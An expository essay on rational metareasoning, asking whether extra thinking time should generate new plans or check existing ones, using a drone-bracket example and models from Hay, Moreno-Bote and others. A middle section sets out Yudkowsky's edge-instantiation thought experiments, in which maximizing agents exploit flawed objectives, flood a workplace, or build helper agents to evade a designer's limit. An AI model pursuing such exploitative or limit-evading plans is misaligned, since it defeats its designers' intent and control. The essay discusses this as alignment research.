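# Does extra deliberation generate new options or scrutinize existing ones?

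## Two ways to use more thinking time

A person or program with more time to think before choosing a plan can look for new plans or check the existing ones. For example, an engineer has to submit a camera bracket for a small drone. The brief asks for the lightest bracket that can hold 40 kilograms in a load test. She has three drafts. All three pass a quick computer simulation, and one is a little lighter than the others. With a day left before the deadline, she can draw more brackets, or she can run finer simulations of the three she has and print one to test in the workshop.

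Each of her drafts is a candidate, meaning a plan or answer that the agent has already found and could choose. Generation is computation that produces more candidates, such as drawing more brackets. Scrutiny is computation that checks existing candidates or refines the estimates of their worth, such as simulating and loading the brackets she has already drawn. "Computation" includes her thinking and bench work as well as running software. Her objective is the standard by which she scores candidates, here low weight, provided the bracket passes the load test. Her budget is the total computation available for this decision, here a day's worth. The stakes are how much the outcomes differ in value under her objective. The choice matters little if the three drafts differ by a gram and all would pass the test, but it matters a good deal if one of them would fail.

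### Deciding what to compute

Rational metareasoning, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed in 1991, is a theory of how to divide thinking time. An agent that follows it chooses which computations to perform, and when to stop, by weighing their expected benefit to the final decision against the time and effort they take. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates the theory with a driver who must react at once to a sudden obstacle and a saver who does better to reason slowly when picking a retirement investment.

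The central quantity is the value of computation, the expected improvement in the final decision from one more computation. Gross value leaves out the cost of that computation, and net value subtracts it. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses net value, so an agent stops thinking when no computation has a positive value. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) defines both. Net value suits the engineer's situation if every extra hour takes her away from other paid work, while gross value is enough if the day is already set aside and she only has to use it well.

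In either case, a computation is valuable only if it changes what the agent finally does. Tuisov stresses that a computation can yield plenty of information and still be nearly worthless for the decision. If the engineer would never choose her heaviest draft, she wastes her time by calculating exactly how much it will carry. She also wastes her time by producing a fourth draft that she can already see will be heavier than the other three.

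Nobody can follow the theory exactly, because finding the best possible sequence of computations is itself intractable, and deciding how to think takes time away from thinking. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that when the underlying reasoner is good, perfect metareasoning will probably do worse than none, because the reasoner alone reaches the same solution with less computation. Some metareasoning can still do better than either extreme. The theory is best read as a standard for judging how effort is divided.

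### Best-of-N

The simplest machine version of the engineer's choice is best-of-N. A program, often a language model, produces N candidates. A verifier, which can be a program, model or person, scores how good each candidate is, and the program returns the one with the highest score. Extra time can go into generation, by raising N, or into scrutiny, by putting more effort into each score.

Suppose writing an answer takes one minute of computing, one reading by the verifier takes another, and the budget is an hour. The program can write thirty answers and have the verifier read each once, or write ten and have the verifier read each five times and average the results. The best of thirty answers is probably better than the best of ten, but the verifier is more likely to miss it.

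Even here, generating options involves a little checking, because a candidate must be scored before it can be chosen. But this checking covers only the new candidates, so the estimates for older ones don't change.

### Where the line blurs

Revision is the most common borderline case. Suppose an engineer loads a printed bracket, sees a crack start at an inner corner, and thickens the corner. Loading the bracket is scrutiny, but the thickened bracket is a new candidate that needs its own test because the old result only partly applies. The two activities are even harder to separate when a language model criticizes and rewrites its answer in one stretch of text.

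Psychologists face the same difficulty when they study people. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, define an option as a mental representation of a candidate for action, and option generation as forming such representations. They add that people may already be evaluating options, and filtering some out, as they form them. For example, nobody wondering what to do with a free hour lists buying seven cans of tomatoes and then buying eight. Examining an option can also produce new ones. Someone who decides to rent a holiday cottage must then think of places to rent one, which is why some models treat decision-making as repeated cycles.

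A workable test is to look at what the computation changed. It generated an option if the agent can now choose something it could not choose before, and it scrutinized an existing option if it changed an estimate about that option. Some computations do both.

Tree search is the clearest example. A program that plans several steps ahead builds a tree of possible actions, the situations that could follow each, and so on. Monte Carlo tree search plays out many simulated continuations and uses the results to rate the actions at the top of the tree. Tuisov points out that a single simulation revises the estimates for every position along its path and may also open positions further down that the program could not examine before. He contrasts this with "bandit" problems, named after slot machines, in which an agent samples from a fixed set of machines and then recommends one. Sampling changes the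 agent's beliefs about the machines but normally reveals nothing new to sample, so it only scrutinizes existing options.

Whether a tree search generates options or scrutinizes existing ones depends on what the program finally has to choose. A chess program that must output only its next move has all its candidates, the legal moves, from the start, so searching deeper in the tree only checks them. A route planner that must output a whole route can generate new candidates as it searches, because any expansion of the tree may complete a route that was not yet on its list. An expansion can also be worth nothing if the program has to stop right afterwards, but worth a lot as a step towards later expansions, so a short-sighted estimate of value can undervalue generating new options.

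### The edge instantiation argument

*Agent Design Space*, a textbook section on how agents differ, notes that an agent can keep its answer from getting worse during a longer search by storing the best solution found so far and returning that. This only works if the agent can tell which solution is best.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Edge instantiation*, argues that for most objectives people might formalize or teach, the maximum lies at an extreme edge of the space of solutions, where the designers would find the result weird or would not recognize it as what they asked for. As an example, he cites Bill Hibbard's suggestion to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile, using pictures of smiling people to train them to recognize success. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently capable agent would fill all the space it could reach with molecule-sized smiley faces, because the count of smiles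 is highest when each smile is as small as possible. He draws on Russell for the general principle that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push every feature the objective leaves free to an extreme value.

The worry goes beyond ambiguous instructions. An agent that maximizes its objective systematically picks an extreme case of what counts as a smile, whereas one that picked at random might do something only slightly odd. Simple patches tend to move the maximizer to another extreme. In Yudkowsky's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace because its objective rates 4,000 buckets above four. When the designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other agents to do the carrying. They then give full marks for four or more buckets, but it keeps building helpers because they raise the probability of a full cauldron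 from 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

Yudkowsky offers this as a hypothesis about advanced agents. He says the problem is hard to patch, but not that it is unsolvable. He also names two assumptions behind the hypothesis: that intelligence alone does not lead an agent to adopt what its designers meant, and that human values are too complex to capture fully in a simple formula. A reader who rejects either assumption has much less reason to worry about the problem.

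Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* makes a companion argument about the width of the search. (Arbital was an online encyclopedia with many articles on aligning AI with human intentions.) A programmer goes through the options she can think of, sees that the highest-scoring one is good, and concludes that a machine maximizing the score will do good. But the machine searches a larger set, which includes an option she never considered that scores higher and serves her purpose far worse. For example, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in a 2009 talk that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing sensory data, and he expected this to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky objected that the machine could gain more by building a device that encrypts long runs of ones and zeros and then reveals the key, so that data that looked random suddenly compresses to almost nothing.

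The encryption device is an exploitative solution, meaning a candidate that scores well because the objective is flawed but serves the intended goal badly. On this account, a machine may behave well while it has few options and change its behavior when it can search further. The cases are all thought experiments, and the change in them comes from generating new options.

### The objection from bounded search

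Real agents do not search that far. *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*, a philosophical paper on planning under limited resources, argues that a realistic agent cannot even aim to find optimal plans. Mallard (2023) explains in *Approaches of non-optimization* that Herbert Simon's alternative was satisficing, or looking for an outcome that is good enough. In the discussion under TurnTrout's *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, an essay against building AI systems to seek whatever plan a grader rates highest, one participant reports considering at most three plans in most planning sessions and relying mostly on habit and the process that suggests plans. The same participant argues that a sensible agent would also avoid searching where it expects to find plans that fool its own evaluation.

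Proponents of the edge instantiation argument grant part of this. Arbital's *Other-izing* accepts that a bounded agent cannot compute the expected utility of every possible action, but objects that satisficing permits too much. A plan that floods the workplace also fills the cauldron, so it meets the threshold just as the modest plan does, and any ranking elsewhere in the system can then decide between them. Yudkowsky imagines this happening through a plan-suggesting routine meant only to save disk space. A different reply, in the discussion under TurnTrout's essay, is that an agent that has ruled out most plans still takes the highest-rated one left, and that people reason their way into cults even though they search very little. Defenders of bounded search answer that the size of the risk matters, and that someone was deliberately deceiving most of the people who joined cults this way.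 The two sides disagree about how common bad plans are among those an agent is likely to think of, which anecdotes about cults do not measure.

The question is also about what a bounded agent does with more computation. Suppose the engineer has a month and a program that draws brackets. If she has it draw a hundred thousand, her search starts to resemble the wide one in the argument, and her limits have only postponed the problem. If she spends the month testing her original three drafts, she adds no new extremes to the set, so the argument from width doesn't apply. One of the three may already be bad, however, and whether testing exposes it depends on what is wrong with it.

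### Estimation error and objective error

Suppose the lightest of her drafts is a lattice of very thin struts. The quick simulation predicts that it will carry 50 kilograms, but it fails at 35. This is estimation error, the difference between a candidate's estimated score and its actual score on the objective. Independent checks reduce it. Repeating the crude simulation would give the same wrong number, but a finer simulation or a workshop test would probably catch the mistake.

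Now suppose the lattice really does hold 40 kilograms every time, but its struts crack after hours of vibration from the drone's motors. The load test involves no vibration, but the intended goal was a bracket that keeps the camera on the drone in flight. This is objective error, the difference between a candidate's actual score on the objective and its worth by the intended goal. Repeating the load test a hundred times would only make the engineer surer that the lattice is the winner. A vibration test would expose the error, but it would measure something the objective leaves out.

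The distinction between estimation error and objective error limits what closing off the search can achieve. An agent has reason to look for estimation error, because choosing a plan it has overestimated lowers its score. It has no such reason to look for objective error, since the lattice is a good bracket by its objective. A program that has only the objective to go on does not notice the problem, though the engineer may, because she knows what brackets are for.

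When the stakes are high, does rational metareasoning favor generating new options or scrutinizing existing ones? A separate question is whether more scrutiny makes an agent more or less likely to select an exploitative solution.

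## What one more option and one more check are worth as stakes rise

The standard mathematical model of choosing computations covers scrutiny alone. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, start from a fixed list of options whose worth the agent does not know exactly. The agent can run computations, each of which costs the same amount, c, and returns some evidence about the options. After every result it revises its estimates and either computes again or stops. When it stops, it takes the option with the highest posterior mean, which is the option's average worth given all the evidence so far. Over many decisions its average payoff is

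E[highest posterior mean on stopping − cN],

where N is the number of computations it ran and E stands for the expected value.

The cost c does not depend on how good the option is. Loading a bad bracket on the bench takes the engineer as long as loading a good one. Hay and colleagues point out that slot-machine problems differ because every pull on a bad machine loses money. A rule designed for slot machines therefore neglects options that look poor, even when a quick simulation might show that one of them is the best.

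The easiest way to value a computation is to assume the agent will choose right after it. The computation's one-step value, before subtracting the time and effort it takes, is the expected value of the highest estimate after the result minus the highest estimate now. This is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the result, and it is zero whenever no possible result would change the choice. If draft A has an estimate of 10, draft B has 8, and a test can move B's estimate by at most 1, then one test of B has a one-step value of zero, although three tests in a row might put B ahead.

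An agent that compares one-step values with costs therefore tends to stop too early. Hay and colleagues prove that it never runs another computation when the best possible policy would stop. *Learning to select computations* describes an emergency manager deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Leaving people in a city that the tornado then hits does great harm, so one simulation in which it misses may not be enough to justify not evacuating, but two or more might be. A manager who uses the one-step rule may therefore order an evacuation without running any simulations.

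The value of perfect information, at the other extreme, is how much better the agent would do on average if it learned everything before choosing. Hay and colleagues show that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most this value divided by c. If knowing the true worth of all three drafts would improve the engineer's choice by $60 on average, and each test costs her $5, the best policy runs at most twelve tests on average.

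The limit applies to the average, so a single decision can exceed it. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one-third or two-thirds. Each simulated success of the second option doubles the odds that it is the better one, and each failure halves them. After one success and one failure, the odds are back where they started, and the agent has the same reason to continue as before. If each simulation takes little enough computation, this can happen again and again, so an agent that follows the best policy occasionally uses more computation than the decision was worth. Very long runs of simulations are exponentially unlikely.

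### Multiplying every payoff

Suppose every payoff becomes k times as large while the cost of a computation stays the same. The average payoff is then

E[k × (highest posterior mean) − cN] = k × E[highest posterior mean − (c/k)N].

The k in front does not affect which policy is best, so the agent should behave exactly as if the payoffs had not changed and the cost of each computation had been divided by k. Hay and colleagues work out a case in which the agent chooses between an option with a known chance of success and one whose chance could be anything from 0 to 1, and a success is worth 1. The best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 when each simulation has a cost c of 0.01. If a success is worth 10 instead, the limit rises to 247.

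Uniformly higher stakes therefore justify a larger budget for thinking, but they do not by themselves favor either generation or scrutiny. The best mix may still differ between a small budget and a large one. If the engineer has already set the day aside and has no other use for it, multiplying all her payoffs by the same factor doesn't change how she should spend it, because the ranking of her possible schedules stays the same.

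Higher stakes make the one-step value a worse guide. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway and colleagues calculated the exact value of another computation in a simple prediction task, where a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, and looked for the formula that best reproduced it. When the penalty for each computation was 0.1, the one-step value minus the penalty reproduced it perfectly. When the penalty was 0.001, the best formula put a weight of 0.76 on the value of perfect information and only 0.46 on the one-step value. Reducing the penalty a hundredfold is equivalent to raising the stakes a hundredfold, so an agent that looks one step ahead does relatively worse as stakes rise.

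### A new option against a check

The selection model can't represent drawing a fourth bracket because its list of options is fixed. The simplest extension treats a new option as a draw from a prior, a probability distribution for how good the next option will be. A draw helps only if it beats the best option so far, so its one-step value is the chance that it does times the average margin when it does. Tuisov uses the same quantity for a search program that has already found one solution.

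Suppose the worth of new options follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent learns each option's exact worth when it draws it. If the best option so far is worth 1, a new draw beats it 16 percent of the time, by an average of 0.53, so the expected gain from drawing is 0.083. If the best so far is worth 2, a new draw beats it 2.3 percent of the time, by an average of 0.37, and the expected gain falls to 0.0085.

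The agent could instead check its two leading options, whose estimates are 0.1 apart. It is still unsure about both, and the check would change the estimated difference between them by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 37 percent of the time the runner-up overtakes the leader, by an average of 0.21, so the check is worth 0.076. That value depends on the gap between the estimates and how far the check can move it, not on whether the options are both mediocre or excellent.

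The draw is therefore slightly better than the check when the best so far is 1, but the check is about nine times better when it is 2. Multiplying all payoffs by ten multiplies these values by ten, so their order doesn't change.

Raising the stakes can change whether a draw or a check is worth more if the two take different amounts of effort. Suppose we subtract 0.05 for the effort of a draw and 0.01 for a check, and the best option so far has a value of 1. At the original stakes, the check is worth more after effort, by 0.066 to 0.033. At ten times the stakes, the draw is worth more, by 0.78 to 0.75, because the difference in benefit now exceeds the difference in effort. Higher stakes favor whichever computation has the larger benefit before effort is subtracted, and that could equally be a check that takes more effort than a draw.

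For draws of this kind, the one-step rule stops at the right moment. The best option so far never gets worse, so the value of another draw never rises, and once it drops below the cost of drawing, it stays there. Hay and colleagues prove that if the one-step rule would stop now and in every situation that could follow, the best policy also stops now. An agent that can only draw, at a cost of 0.02 per draw, should continue until it finds an option worth about 1.7, which takes roughly twenty draws on average. At ten times the stakes, it should continue until it finds one worth about 2.5, which takes roughly 160.

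These results depend heavily on the bell curve, which makes outstanding options extremely rare. A Pareto distribution, which economists often use for wealth, has a much heavier tail. With a tail exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1, the chance that a draw exceeds m is 1/m². Draws that exceed m are on average m above it, so if the best option so far has value m, one more draw adds 1/m on average.

| Best option so far | One draw, normal | One draw, Pareto | One check on two close leaders |
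|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 1.0 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.0085 | 0.5 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 0.000007 | 0.25 | 0.076 |

Under the Pareto distribution, drawing another option is worth more than this check until the best option so far is worth about 13. By then a draw improves on the best less than 1 percent of the time, but the rare improvements are large enough to justify drawing. The figures for the normal distribution are the better guide if most brackets are minor variations on each other, but the agent should keep generating options for much longer if one design in a hundred halves the weight.

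Generating a new option can also make it worthwhile to check an existing one. Hay and colleagues describe two uncertain options, each with two equally likely values: the first is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and the second 0.25 or 1.75. If these are the only options, learning the second's exact worth is useless, because even at 0.25 it beats the first's average of 0. If the agent also has a third option that is certainly worth 1, it can choose that when the second turns out to be worth 0.25, so checking the second is now worth 0.375. Checking the first is worth 0.25 with or without the third. Hay and colleagues use the example to show that no score based on one option alone can determine which option to check next.

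### When only the possible loss grows

In many high-stakes decisions, a good outcome is worth about as much as usual, but a bad one is much worse. Suppose the engineer can submit her lightest draft or withdraw. If she submits, the draft passes with probability 0.98 and earns her 5, or it breaks with probability 0.02 and she loses a client worth 100. Withdrawing is worth 0. Submitting is worth 2.9 on average, so without further information she submits.

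A perfect check would tell her when to withdraw. It saves her 100 in 2 percent of cases, so it is worth 2.0. If the loss doubles to 200, the check is worth 4.0.

She could also spend the time looking for a safer draft. Suppose she has a 30 percent chance of finding one that gains 4 for certain. At the original loss, this search is worth 0.3 × (4 − 2.9), or 0.33. When the loss doubles, her current plan is worth 0.9 on average, so the search is worth 0.3 × (4 − 0.9), or 0.93. The check is still worth more, but the value of the search has grown by a larger proportion.

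Generating a new plan becomes more valuable as the possible loss grows only when the new plan avoids that loss. If the search has a 30 percent chance of finding a draft that earns 6 but carries the same 2 percent risk, the search is worth 0.29 at either size of loss. In practice, the engineer also has to test a new draft before she can call its gain certain, so some of the 0.93 comes from scrutiny.

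Both values stop rising once the loss reaches 245, where submitting the untested draft is worth exactly 0. At any larger loss she withdraws unless she learns something new, so the size of the loss no longer matters to her. The perfect check is then worth 4.9, because it lets her submit a draft she would otherwise withdraw, and the search for a sure gain of 4 is worth 1.2.

Real checks are imperfect, and the size of the possible loss can determine whether one is worth running. Suppose a check catches half the bad drafts and raises a false alarm on a tenth of the good ones. If a failure means a loss of 40, the check is worth nothing, because the draft is worth submitting even after an alarm. The check is worth 0.51 when the loss is 100, and 1.51 when it is 200. A larger possible loss can therefore justify crude tests that the engineer was right to skip before, provided her objective counts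 the loss.

Tuisov backs his warning about informative but useless computations with a proof that choosing computations by how much information they yield can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the available benefit. His construction pairs an even-odds question that hardly affects the payoff with a less uncertain question that affects it greatly. For the engineer, the first might be which of two drafts is a gram lighter, and the second whether the favorite will break. Learning which draft is lighter yields one bit of information, as much as a coin toss. Learning whether the favorite will break protects her from losing the client but yields only 0.14 bits, because the risk is just 2 percent.

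Conversely, Tuisov proves that a computation that yields very little information cannot be worth much when losses are bounded. The upper limit on a computation's value is proportional to the largest possible loss, so it rises with the stakes. This limit can be far above the actual value. For the engineer's perfect check, the limit is 22 and the actual value is 2.0.

### Computations that open up others

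So far, each draw has produced a finished option. But some computations, such as some expansions in a tree search, only prepare for later ones, and a one-step value misses their benefit. Tuisov includes it in what he calls the dynamic value, the reduction in expected loss when the agent runs a computation and then uses the rest of its budget as well as possible.

Suppose the engineer's best draft is worth 2 and she has two hours left. She can draw ordinary brackets at one an hour, their worth following the normal distribution above, or spend an hour on the check worth 0.076. She could also spend an hour learning to work in carbon fiber. She would produce no bracket in that hour, but her later drafts would vary twice as much in worth, with the same average of 0. Each carbon-fiber draft would improve on a best of 2 by 0.167 on average.

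If she looks only one hour ahead, learning is worth 0, an ordinary draft 0.0085 and the check 0.076, so she runs the check. Over the full two hours, two ordinary drafts are worth less than 0.017 together, and two rounds of checking are worth about 0.12 if the second can change the estimates as much as the first. Learning and then drafting one carbon-fiber bracket is worth 0.167, the most of these plans, even though learning is worth 0 when she looks only one hour ahead.

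The same short-sightedness affects scrutiny. Hay and colleagues simulated choices among 25 options and found that the one-step rule's performance stopped improving as the penalty for each computation fell. The rule soon stopped because no single further simulation could change the choice. Each computation in this problem refined an estimate without adding options, so the rule was undervaluing repetition. Higher stakes justify more follow-up work, which raises the value of a first step that is useful only after several others, such as learning a technique or starting a series of tests.

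When an agent generates options, where it looks also affects what it is likely to find. Klimenko, Kurniawati and Gallagher (2018), in *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search*, argue that the selection model cannot describe a program that builds a tree of plans, and they propose a model that can. In their model, each computation adds one position to the tree. The program has a prior for what a new position will be like, given features of the position it came from, such as its estimated distance from the goal. New options from a promising branch therefore have a different distribution from those on a poor one, whereas the bracket example used a single distribution for every draft.

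Klimenko and colleagues also assume that the search has a constant probability of being cut off at any moment, and that the program then returns the best solution it has found. Computing the best policy exactly would take far too long because the number of possible trees grows so quickly. They approximate it by always expanding the branch with the highest expected rate of improvement in the near future, including improvements that need several further steps. On randomly generated trees, this method beat the leading alternatives in most of the settings they tried. However, these trees are an easy test because the program's prior matches the process that generated them.

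### Options nobody has thought of

Outside such tests, it is less clear where a prior for new options could come from. In *Decision theory and the rationality of further deliberation*, Douven (2002) calls the idea that an agent is simply given its options a fiction of Bayesian decision theory. A person who chooses the better of two plans may still deserve criticism for considering only two. Douven argues that a recognizably Bayesian theory can take this into account.

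An obvious objection to any such theory is that the engineer can say how likely her second draft is to fail, because she has it in front of her, but she cannot list the brackets she has not thought of. So it seems she cannot give each of them a probability and a worth. Without those, one more draw has no definite value to compare with that of one more check.

Ackerman, Douven and colleagues (2020), in *Satisficing, meta-reasoning, and the rationality of further deliberation*, look for a model of when to seek further options. They consider the "secretary problem," in which an employer interviews applicants one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. It fits the engineer poorly, since she can always return to an earlier draft. They also examine classic Bayesian decision theory and bounded rationality, and conclude that none of the three models explains both how people search and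 what makes continuing to search rational. Their own proposal combines Douven's earlier account with psychological work on meta-reasoning, the way people monitor and control their own thinking.

Despite the objection, the engineer can value another draw without knowing what her next draft will look like. She only needs a probability for how good it will be, and her past drafts give her some evidence of that. If she has drafted twenty brackets and the order of good and bad drafts is random, the chance that the twenty-first is the best yet is 1 in 21, whatever the distribution of quality, as long as no two drafts tie. The order isn't random if she is running out of ideas, which lowers the chance, or getting better at the work, which raises it.

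Past yield is a much weaker guide to how large an improvement would be. The value of another draft depends on how designs better than her best so far are distributed, and she hasn't seen any of those, so she has to extrapolate. From twenty drafts she can rarely tell whether outstanding designs are as scarce as under the normal distribution or as common as under the Pareto. If her best so far is 2, another draft is worth nearly sixty times as much under the Pareto as under the normal.

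A similar gap affects scrutiny when the danger is a rare failure. Tuisov notes that his framework needs a predictive model for computations the agent has not yet run, and a wrong model can rank them badly. The value of 2.0 for the engineer's perfect check assumed a failure rate of 2 percent. If she tested fifty brackets with that risk, she would still see no failures more than a third of the time.

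## Theory: how the best split changes as the budget grows

Higher stakes justify a larger budget for thinking. Whether they also favor new options over further checks depends on how the best split between the two changes as the budget grows. In *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma*, Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2020) solved a simple version of this problem in which the agent must plan all its checks before seeing any results.

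Suppose the engineer sends her brackets to an outside laboratory. Each draft has a pass rate, the probability that a printed copy survives the load test, and she wants the draft with the highest pass rate. She has plenty of drafts, and before any testing, every pass rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each. The laboratory will run C tests, and she must say in advance how many each draft gets. When the results arrive, she submits the draft with the highest estimated pass rate. If a draft passed n of its L tests, the estimate is (n + 1)/(L + 2), so an untested draft starts at one-half.

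If she gives L tests to each of M drafts, the draft she submits has an average pass rate of

1 − [1^M + 2^M + … + (L + 1)^M] / [(L + 1)^M × (L + 2)].

With four tests, she does best to test four drafts once each, for an average of 0.65. Testing two drafts twice each gives 0.61. With ten tests, five drafts tested twice each (0.72) beat ten drafts tested once each (0.67). Moreno-Bote and colleagues find that one test per draft is best for budgets of up to five tests, and again at seven. Beyond that, the best number of drafts grows roughly as the square root of the budget. With 100 tests, the formula gives:

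| Drafts | Tests per draft | Average pass rate of the draft she submits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.66 |

When she tests 100 drafts once each, about fifty pass and she can't tell them apart. More drafts don't help, because a draft that passes its single test has an estimate of only two-thirds. With L tests per draft, her average can never exceed (L + 1)/(L + 2), the estimate for a draft that passes every test. If she tests only two drafts, unlimited testing gets her the better one, which also averages two-thirds. With M drafts, that ceiling is M/(M + 1). She therefore loses about 1/L by limiting the tests per draft and about 1/M by limiting the number of drafts. Since M × L is fixed, she keeps both losses small by making M and L about equal.

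The square-root rule gives about 10 drafts with 10 tests each when the budget is 100 tests, and about 100 drafts with 100 tests each when it is 10,000. The first test of a draft adds it to the options she is considering, and later tests scrutinize it. First tests fall from 10 percent of the budget to 1 percent, so nearly all of the added budget goes to scrutiny even though she considers more drafts.

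The model also leaves out the work of producing each draft and counts only the tests toward the budget. If drawing a bracket uses as much of the budget as ten tests, the same formula puts the best number of drafts for a budget of 100 at five or six rather than ten.

### Two meanings of "depth"

Moreno-Bote and colleagues use "breadth" for sampling many options and "depth" for sampling a few options many times. In tree search, depth usually means looking more steps ahead. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022), in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, study a planner that spreads a limited number of samples over a very large tree of possible actions. They find that the planner generally does best by following a few branches through many levels. When samples are few and rewards are rare, however, it does slightly better by sampling broadly near the top of the tree.

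Looking further ahead can generate options, as it does when a program must output a whole route. A result that favors deep tree search is therefore not evidence that an agent should spend more time checking the plans it already has.

### How common good options are

The best split also depends on how many of the options are good. Moreno-Bote and colleagues compare a "rich" environment, where the average pass rate is 75 percent and bad options are rare, with a "poor" one, where the average is 25 percent and good options are rare. Sampling each option once stops being best at a budget of about three samples in the rich environment and about ten in the poor one. With 20 samples, the best plan covers around five options in the rich environment and about ten in the poor one, where no option gets more than three samples.

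The best number of options to sample also grows faster with the budget in the poor environment, roughly as the budget to the power 0.64, compared with 0.49 in the rich environment. As good options become extremely rare, the budget at which repeated sampling becomes worthwhile rises without limit. *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions* (2022) examines how people handle the same trade-off.

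When good options are rare, it makes sense to generate more of them only if a little testing is enough to identify a good one. Suppose one draft in a hundred is excellent and passes 90 percent of its tests, while the rest pass half of theirs. If the engineer tests 100 drafts once each, she probably has an excellent one, but about fifty drafts pass and she has to pick among them at random, so she ends up with an excellent draft about 2 percent of the time. If she tests ten drafts ten times each, she usually has no excellent draft, but she can recognize one when she has it, and she succeeds about 8 percent of the time.

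Now suppose the ordinary drafts pass only 1 percent of their tests. Excellent drafts are as rare as before, but a single pass is now strong evidence that a draft is excellent. Testing 100 drafts once each finds an excellent one about 40 percent of the time. Testing ten drafts finds one at most 10 percent of the time, because the ten include an excellent draft only that often.

### Graded results and thick tails

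Many checks give a measurement rather than a pass or fail. Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2022), in *Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models*, study an agent that divides a fixed amount of time among options, as finely as it likes, and accumulates noisy evidence about each. They define its capacity as the total time multiplied by the variance in worth among the options, divided by the variance of the noise per unit of time. One unit of capacity spent on an option gives a measurement of its worth whose noise variance equals the variance in worth among the options.

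When total capacity is far below one, the agent should examine five options, however their worth is distributed. Splitting the time among M options makes each reading noisier by a factor of √M. But the highest reading stands further above the average when there are more of them, by 0.56 standard deviations for two readings, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. Dividing these figures by √M to account for the noise gives 0.40, 0.52 and 0.49, and five gives the highest result of any number of options. Examining four or six options instead loses only about 1 percent of the gain.

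At larger capacities, the number of options again grows more slowly than capacity, but the rate depends on the distribution. If worth is uniformly distributed between two limits, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote find that the number grows roughly as the cube root of capacity. This is slower than in the pass-or-fail model because the noise here is as large for the best options as for the rest. In the pass-or-fail model, a draft that nearly always passes gives very consistent results, so a few tests are enough to separate the best drafts from the good ones.

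A normal distribution has no upper limit, so a new option could always be better than all the earlier ones. The formula for expected worth is highest with about 50 options and two units of capacity each when total capacity is 100, and with roughly 1,900 options and about five units each when it is 10,000. With a hundred times the capacity, the best split therefore has nearly forty times as many options but less than three times as much scrutiny of each.

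The table below compares three ways to divide 10,000 checks. The first column of results uses the pass-or-fail model with uniform pass rates. The other two use graded checks with noise of standard deviation 1, one with the normal distribution of worth from the earlier bracket example and the other with the Pareto. Each figure is the average worth of the agent's chosen option, so figures are comparable only within a column.

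| Split | Uniform pass rates | Normal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 options, 100 checks each | 0.98 | 2.5 | 18 |
| 2,000 options, 5 checks each | 0.86 | 3.1 | 79 |
| 10,000 options, 1 check each | 0.67 | 2.7 | 177 |

The best split is different for each distribution. With the Pareto distribution, the best of 10,000 options is worth about twice as much as the runner-up on average, so one noisy check is nearly always enough to identify it. An agent that followed the square-root rule here would lose 90 percent of the value it could get. An agent therefore needs to know how thick the tail is to choose the best split for a large budget.

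In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) find a similar dependence in the experiments that internet companies run on their users. In an A/B test, a company shows a new feature to some users and compares them with users who don't see it. If the tails of the distribution of idea quality are not too thick, the company should run a few large tests. If the tails are very thick, it should run many small tests, because most of its gains come from rare, large successes that small tests can detect.

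A rough calculation shows when it is better to split users between tests of two ideas than to test one idea on all of them. Suppose an untested idea does slight harm on average, so the company adopts one only on good evidence. A very small test can reveal only effects several times as large as its noise, which falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of users. If the chance that an effect exceeds x falls as 1/x^a, the test's expected gain grows roughly as n^((a − 1)/2). When a is 2, a half-size test keeps 71 percent of the gain, so two half-size tests of different ideas yield 1.4 times as much as one full-size test. When a is 5, a half-size test keeps only 25 percent, so two yield half as much. The two approaches break even when a is 3.

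The engineer's problem differs in one respect. A company can adopt every idea that tests well, while she can submit only one bracket.

### Options that share an uncertainty

All these models assume that the options are independent. In practice, one engineer's drafts tend to succeed or fail together, for instance if she prints them all in the same nylon. *More Paths or More Contrast?* (Gans and Gius, 2026) distinguishes the number of paths an organization tests from the contrast among them. If the organization knows that all the paths are viable and only has to rank them, a larger budget makes a broader portfolio more attractive. If it is unsure whether the paths will work at all, and for a reason common to all of them, extra paths partly repeat the same test.

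If the engineer could learn the exact worth of every draft, the best of ten independent drafts would be 1.54 standard deviations better than the average draft. If the ten had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the best would be only 0.49 standard deviations better. With just two drafts and a correlation of −1, so that one does well exactly when the other does badly, the better one would be 0.80 standard deviations above average. A nylon bracket and an aluminum one can therefore be worth more than ten variations in nylon, even though they won't be perfect opposites.

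With three drafts, she can no longer make every pair opposites, because the average correlation between pairs cannot fall below −0.5. Each draft also gets a smaller share of the tests. Gans and Gius show that under some conditions these disadvantages outweigh the extra chance of a good result, and that testing two sharply contrasting paths beats both testing one thoroughly and testing three or more. In such cases, the number of options is a poor measure of how widely the agent has searched.

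### Checking in rounds

So far, the agent has had to fix its whole plan in advance. If it sees results as they arrive, it can stop checking weak candidates early. Sequential halving is a simple way to do this. The agent checks every candidate the same number of times, drops the worse half, divides the same total number of checks equally among the survivors, and repeats until one remains.

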